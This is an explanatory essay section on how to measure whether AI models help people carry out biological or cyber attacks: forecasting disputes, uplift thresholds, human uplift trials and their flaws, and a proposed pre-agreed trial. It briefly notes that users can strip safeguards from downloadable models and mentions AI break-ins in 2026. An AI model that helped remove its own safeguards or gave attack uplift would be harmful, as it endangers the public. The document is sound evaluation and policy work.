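### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a trusted theory or a good track record. They say that human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no such theory.

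They add that a good record on ordinary questions does not show skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. With one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk without anyone finding out. They argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such forecasts, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

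They criticized forecasts of extinction but accept forecasts of test scores and economic effects. Forecasts of biological risk fall between the two. Past epidemics give some evidence of how many people a new one might kill, and a trial can measure laboratory success. But an estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is almost impossible to check. A century without one would be only about 3.4 times as likely if the risk were 0.3% a year as if it were 1.5%.

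Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on guesses. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions too. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. Without a number, "negligible" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another.

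An example of hers shows what numbers can reveal, though not in the way she intended. A sceptic thinks that the chance of AI causing extinction is one in a million, and that there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyber-attack shutting down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures contradict one another, because the route through the cyber-attack alone gives

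0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000,

which is ten times the sceptic's total. Had the sceptic said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would be "a worrying sign", nobody would have noticed the problem.

Writing down the numbers shows where people disagree and whether their beliefs are consistent, but it does not make a guess about how many people would attempt an attack any more reliable. The exact risk may not matter for cheap measures with other benefits, such as checking DNA orders, which makes sense whether the annual risk is 0.1% or 1%. It matters more for decisions that give up large benefits, such as withholding a model that could speed up medical research. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether it is large enough to justify such a decision.

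## Which evidence could both sides accept?

No one has measured the inputs that matter most to risk models, so optimists and pessimists can build theirs on different guesses and never have to agree. To narrow the disagreement, they need bridging evidence, which links a capability test to real-world risk and which both sides accept beforehand as informative. Such evidence has to meet five conditions.

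1. Each side says in advance which result would change its view.
2. The study is large enough to detect that result.
3. The people, tasks and tools resemble the feared case.
4. The result arrives while people can still act on it.
5. Researchers can run the study without creating the danger they are studying.

Even if the two sides start from very different beliefs, both could accept a trial's result if they agreed beforehand how strongly each possible result would favour one view. Suppose they agree that a certain result is ten times as likely if AI makes biological attacks much easier as if it doesn't. An optimist who saw a 10% chance that AI makes attacks much easier should raise that to 53% after such a result. If the trial instead produces a result that is ten times as likely if AI doesn't make attacks much easier, a pessimist who was 90% sure that it does should drop to 47%. Without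 such an agreement, each side can find a reason to discount an unwelcome result.

### What the two sides already agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to find common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI radically transforms the world within a few years. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They published the result in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

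Both groups expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Both also think benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is in practice, though they disagree about how much. Neither group would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

These agreements rule out some evidence. If both sides expect AI to saturate the benchmarks and to fail at some simple errands, neither result gives either side a reason to change its mind. More usefully, both groups want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the models, and the public to learn of safety incidents quickly. They also said they were working on measurements that would show early which side's predicted future was coming.

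The article is mainly about how fast AI will change the economy and science, so those measurements may be weak evidence of whether a novice can make a virus. Still, Narayanan has met the first condition. According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. But people could disagree about whether an assistant was "fairly general", so such a commitment also needs a test and a judge.

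### How much uplift is too much

AI companies' safety rules have the same weakness. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording. OpenAI asks whether a model would "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic asks whether it would "significantly help" people deploy certain weapons, but neither company specifies how many more people would have to succeed.

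In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety rules of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own rules, but a violation is hard to prove when those rules set no measurable limit.

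Researchers have suggested numbers, but these can conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, uses a gain of 15 percentage points as his example of a larger effect. A result can reach one of these numbers and fall well short of the other, because one is a ratio and the other is a difference.

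| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio of at least 5? | Gain of at least 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | Yes (6) | No (5 points) |
| 5% | 20% | No (4) | Yes (15 points) |

The Active Site result can also be read both ways. Its confidence interval for the ratio ends at 2.62, so a company could call the models safe if it worried only about a fivefold gain, but not if it worried about a doubling.

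Ratios are also a problem when nobody succeeds without AI, because the ratio is then infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has made a new kind of attacker possible. That makes sense if 30 people out of 100 succeed with AI and none succeed without it. But the ratio is also infinite if one person out of 20 succeeds with AI and none out of 20 without it, and luck could easily explain that difference.

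### Trials as a check on cheaper tests

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the possible evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from first principles | Very low | They rarely convince a sceptic |
| Tests of the model alone | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and less to repeat | Their link to harm is poorly understood |
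| Laboratory trials with people | Millions of dollars | They are slow, and each covers one kind of person and task |
| Actual attacks and near-misses | Possibly many lives | They come too late, and AI's part is hard to prove |

Trials and tests differ less in cost than the table suggests. Righetti puts the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, at $2.9 million. A test is cheap to rerun on the next model, but most tests now become too easy within months, so developers have to keep paying for new ones. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise a trial. The first trial took a team of four more than a year.

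Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, covering several companies' models at once. Adding a model costs little once the participants are in the laboratory. At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could pay jointly. Developers would still run cheap tests on each release, and the trials would show whether those tests could be trusted.

SecureBio uses the term "correlates of uplift" for tests that could stand in for a trial of whether a model helps novices. The idea comes from vaccine research, where a blood measurement can replace a long trial once researchers know that it predicts protection. If novices in a trial failed because a model gave them a wrong design, researchers could ask every later model the same question at almost no cost. The recount of cloning failures in the 2025 trial is a start, since it identified mistakes that 2026 models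 no longer make.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more formal version, which fits an equation to past trials:

predicted uplift = b₁ × score on test 1 + b₂ × score on test 2 + …

Each b measures how much uplift has risen with a higher score on that test. Developers could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and reserve human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. There is very little data to fit at present. The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed supply nine ratios, between 0.94 and 2.5, all from written work. Better models also tend to score higher on every test, so a handful of trials could not show which test mattered.

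Optimists' deeper objection is that people keep treating stand-ins as proof. They use a question set to stand in for a written plan, a written plan to stand in for laboratory work on something harmless, and that laboratory work to stand in for an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a stand-in if uplift on it had a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the dangerous task. A stand-in that only just qualified would account for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task. Researchers also can't safely measure that uplift, so they would have to check the stand-in against other harmless tasks and hope that the relationship carried over.

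Pessimists object to the timing. Companies released four leading models while the Active Site trial was running. If trials start every six months and last two, the trial of a model released just after one begins would end about eight months after the model's release, and the data would still need analysing. On cyber tasks, the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. If the gap in biology is similar, people may be able to download an equally capable model before the trial of the closed one has finished.

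That would undermine the proposal, because Righetti intends it only for releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. No one can recall a model that people have downloaded. He suggests that a trial could run continuously during a dangerous period, with new participants joining as new models appear, and that companies should have safeguards ready before any trial shows a need for them.

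The delay affects null results more than positive ones. A reader's comment under SecureBio's article points out that if one model gives substantial uplift, its more capable successors presumably do too. A positive result therefore stays informative, while a null result starts to go out of date when the next model appears.

### Why trials mislead

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials, on subjects from biology to education. The interviewees' complaints explain why both sides can usually find fault with a result.

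- Control groups are hard to keep free of AI. One practitioner expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because people without the drug usually can't get hold of it.
- Models can change during a study. A practitioner planning a cyber trial found that what seemed to be the same model had begun to refuse far more requests.
- Users improve. A complete beginner may get nothing from AI today and a good deal after six months of practice.
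- A trial covers one route to a harm. If AI does not help on that route, it may still help on others.

Cheating can hide a large effect. Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI and 20% with it, and that a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI. The control group's success rate becomes

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%,

and the measured ratio falls from 4 to 2.5.

Most of these problems have remedies. Researchers can lend the control group locked-down laptops, offer an amnesty afterwards to anyone who admits to cheating, and get developers to keep a model unchanged until the study ends. Training can only partly make up for participants' inexperience. One practitioner said that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with AI now from how well they would do after years of practice. A trial measures current performance, but a company deciding whether to release a model wants to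 know how well practiced users would do.

Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single trial can settle whether a system is safe, and that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. One practitioner who took part in their study suggested that researchers record beforehand what they think each result would mean for the real world, which comes close to a pre-agreement. Paskov and colleagues could recruit only one person from an AI company, so they may have missed problems specific to developers' own trials.

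Vaccaro and colleagues add two statistical rules. They want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. And a company that claims safety should have to show that the whole plausible range of effects lies below an agreed limit, not just that the trial found no significant difference.

### Trials with experts, and longer tasks for AI

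SecureBio expects the first people to carry out an AI-assisted biological attack to be people who were already almost capable of one. A trial with biologists would resemble that case better than a trial with novices, but it would need many participants. If half of the biologists succeed without AI, researchers would need about 125 in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 70% with AI. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview had 12 people in the group that used the model.

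The commenter on SecureBio's article who raised the point about successor models also suggests a cheaper design. Experts write laboratory protocols, some with AI and some without, and an experienced practitioner tries them out. If the practitioner did not know which protocols came from AI users, and the target was harmless, the trial would answer the optimists' complaint that a better plan on paper proves nothing. It would still not account for the skill of the person who has to carry out the plan.

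One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed sees companies' phased model releases as a missed opportunity to learn, since the order in which people get access can work like an experiment. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access to its models in September. If the company chose by lottery which approved laboratories to admit first, researchers could compare how often experiments succeeded there and in the laboratories still waiting. This comparison would measure uplift for experts doing legitimate work, at little extra risk.

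Projects such as CRUX give AI agents long, open-ended tasks instead of short test questions. These suit optimists, who complain that benchmarks leave out the complications of real work, and researchers can finish them much faster than a laboratory trial. But each takes so much effort that researchers can run only a few. An agent that completes three tasks out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, since an agent with that rate would complete all three about 5% of the time. Results from an agent working alone on a legitimate task are also better evidence about cyber-attacks than about biology, where someone has to handle the material.

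### Incidents, usage records and downloadable models

Optimists would find incidents the hardest evidence to dismiss, but pessimists would be most reluctant to wait for them. The AI Futures Project rejects the view that people should wait until a risk is close before preparing for it. SecureBio makes the same point about biological attacks, where certainty might come only after a catastrophe, and adds that even an attack might not settle the question. Investigations of the anthrax letters and of Aum Shinrikyo took years, and proving that a nearly capable attacker would have failed without AI would be even harder.

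Near-misses avoid the worst of this problem. The AI break-ins of 2026 did limited damage but showed that hacking skills measured in tests can work on real companies. For deliberate plots, investigators would need to compare how far plotters got with AI and without it. The small number of cases would still be a problem. Suppose police foil 20 plots, and 6 of the 10 that used AI had reached a laboratory, compared with 2 of the 10 that didn't. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

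AI companies hold records of many more attempts. Anthropic says it has repeatedly shut down misuse, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons. Such statements suggest that some people try, but outsiders can't tell how many of the attempts were dangerous. Suppose ten million people ask a model about biology in a month and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand will flag about 10,000 people, only nine of whom are planning an attack. A count of blocked requests would be much more informative if independent reviewers read a random sample and published the share that looked serious.

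Downloadable models allow a comparison that needs no volunteers. The two sides would choose a capability level, wait until a model that anyone can download reaches it, and compare the harm before and after. Because users can strip the safeguards from such a model, it would be harder to attribute a lack of harm to refusals. But everyone gets the model at once, which leaves no group without access, so researchers would have to compare crimes that AI makes easier with crimes that it doesn't. If data thefts through hacked servers rose by 30% while data thefts through stolen laptops rose by 5%, the difference of 25 percentage points would be a rough estimate of AI's effect, provided that nothing else had affected only the server thefts.

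This could work within a year for cybercrime and fraud, where there are thousands of cases. It fails for biological attacks because there are too few to show a change, and even if a change appeared, no one could recall the model.

### Whether Britain's new laboratory will run the trials

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits for using their models. The public money alone ($134 million at the exchange rate in Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*) would pay for about 70 trials like Active Site's.

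The UK's planned AI biosecurity lab may not run any uplift trials. The government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. It doesn't mention uplift trials. Hindustan Times describes a second aim, to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, but the wording is the newspaper's. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* notes that details of the lab's remit have yet to emerge.

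If the lab did run trials, two-thirds of its resources could come from companies whose products it was testing. AISI looks like a better place to run them, and it was given another £120 million in the same announcement. In a 2026 job advertisement, AISI describes a team that studies chemical and biological misuse and includes the virologists and behavioural scientists a trial needs. But AISI doesn't commit to a laboratory trial in the advertisement either.

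### A worked agreement

Active Site's planned repeat of its 2025 trial would be a good subject for a first agreement, because both sides know the original and its flaws. Nobody has signed the terms below, which show how specific such an agreement would have to be.

- The trial has 280 novices, half with the best AI models available when it starts and half with only the internet. Safety filters are off, and the models do not change during the trial.
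- The outcome is the share of people who complete all three core tasks within eight weeks.
- A gain of 15 percentage points is the effect that both sides want the trial to detect.
- If the AI group's success rate is at least 10 points higher, the optimists concede.
- If the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain lies below 10 points, the pessimists concede.
- Otherwise nobody concedes, and Active Site recruits more people.

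If 6.6% of the internet group succeeds, as in 2025, the chances of each outcome are roughly as follows.

| True gain from AI | Optimists concede | Nobody concedes | Pessimists concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 5 points | 9% | 61% | 30% |
| 15 points | 91% | 9% | Under 1% |

The trial would rarely give a misleading result if AI had a large effect or none. If the true gain were 5 points, the result would probably be inconclusive, and both sides should know that before they sign. The trial would include almost twice as many people as in 2025. If the cost rose in proportion, it would be at most about $3.5 million, but it would probably be less because most of the cost is fixed.

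The concessions need limits as well. If the trial went against the optimists, they would accept that laboratory work no longer holds novices back as it did in 2025, and that companies should keep strong safeguards on any model that scores as well on the tests as the models in the trial. They could still believe that few people want to carry out an attack, and that DNA screening would stop many of those who do.

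If the trial went against them, pessimists would accept that high virology scores alone don't justify tighter restrictions to protect against novices. They could still worry about experts, whom the trial did not test. During the trial, the same models would also answer the cloning design questions on their own. The pessimists' concession would lapse once a new model beat those models' score by a margin fixed in advance. Active Site would then have to run the trial again, and the pessimists could argue for caution until it reported the results.
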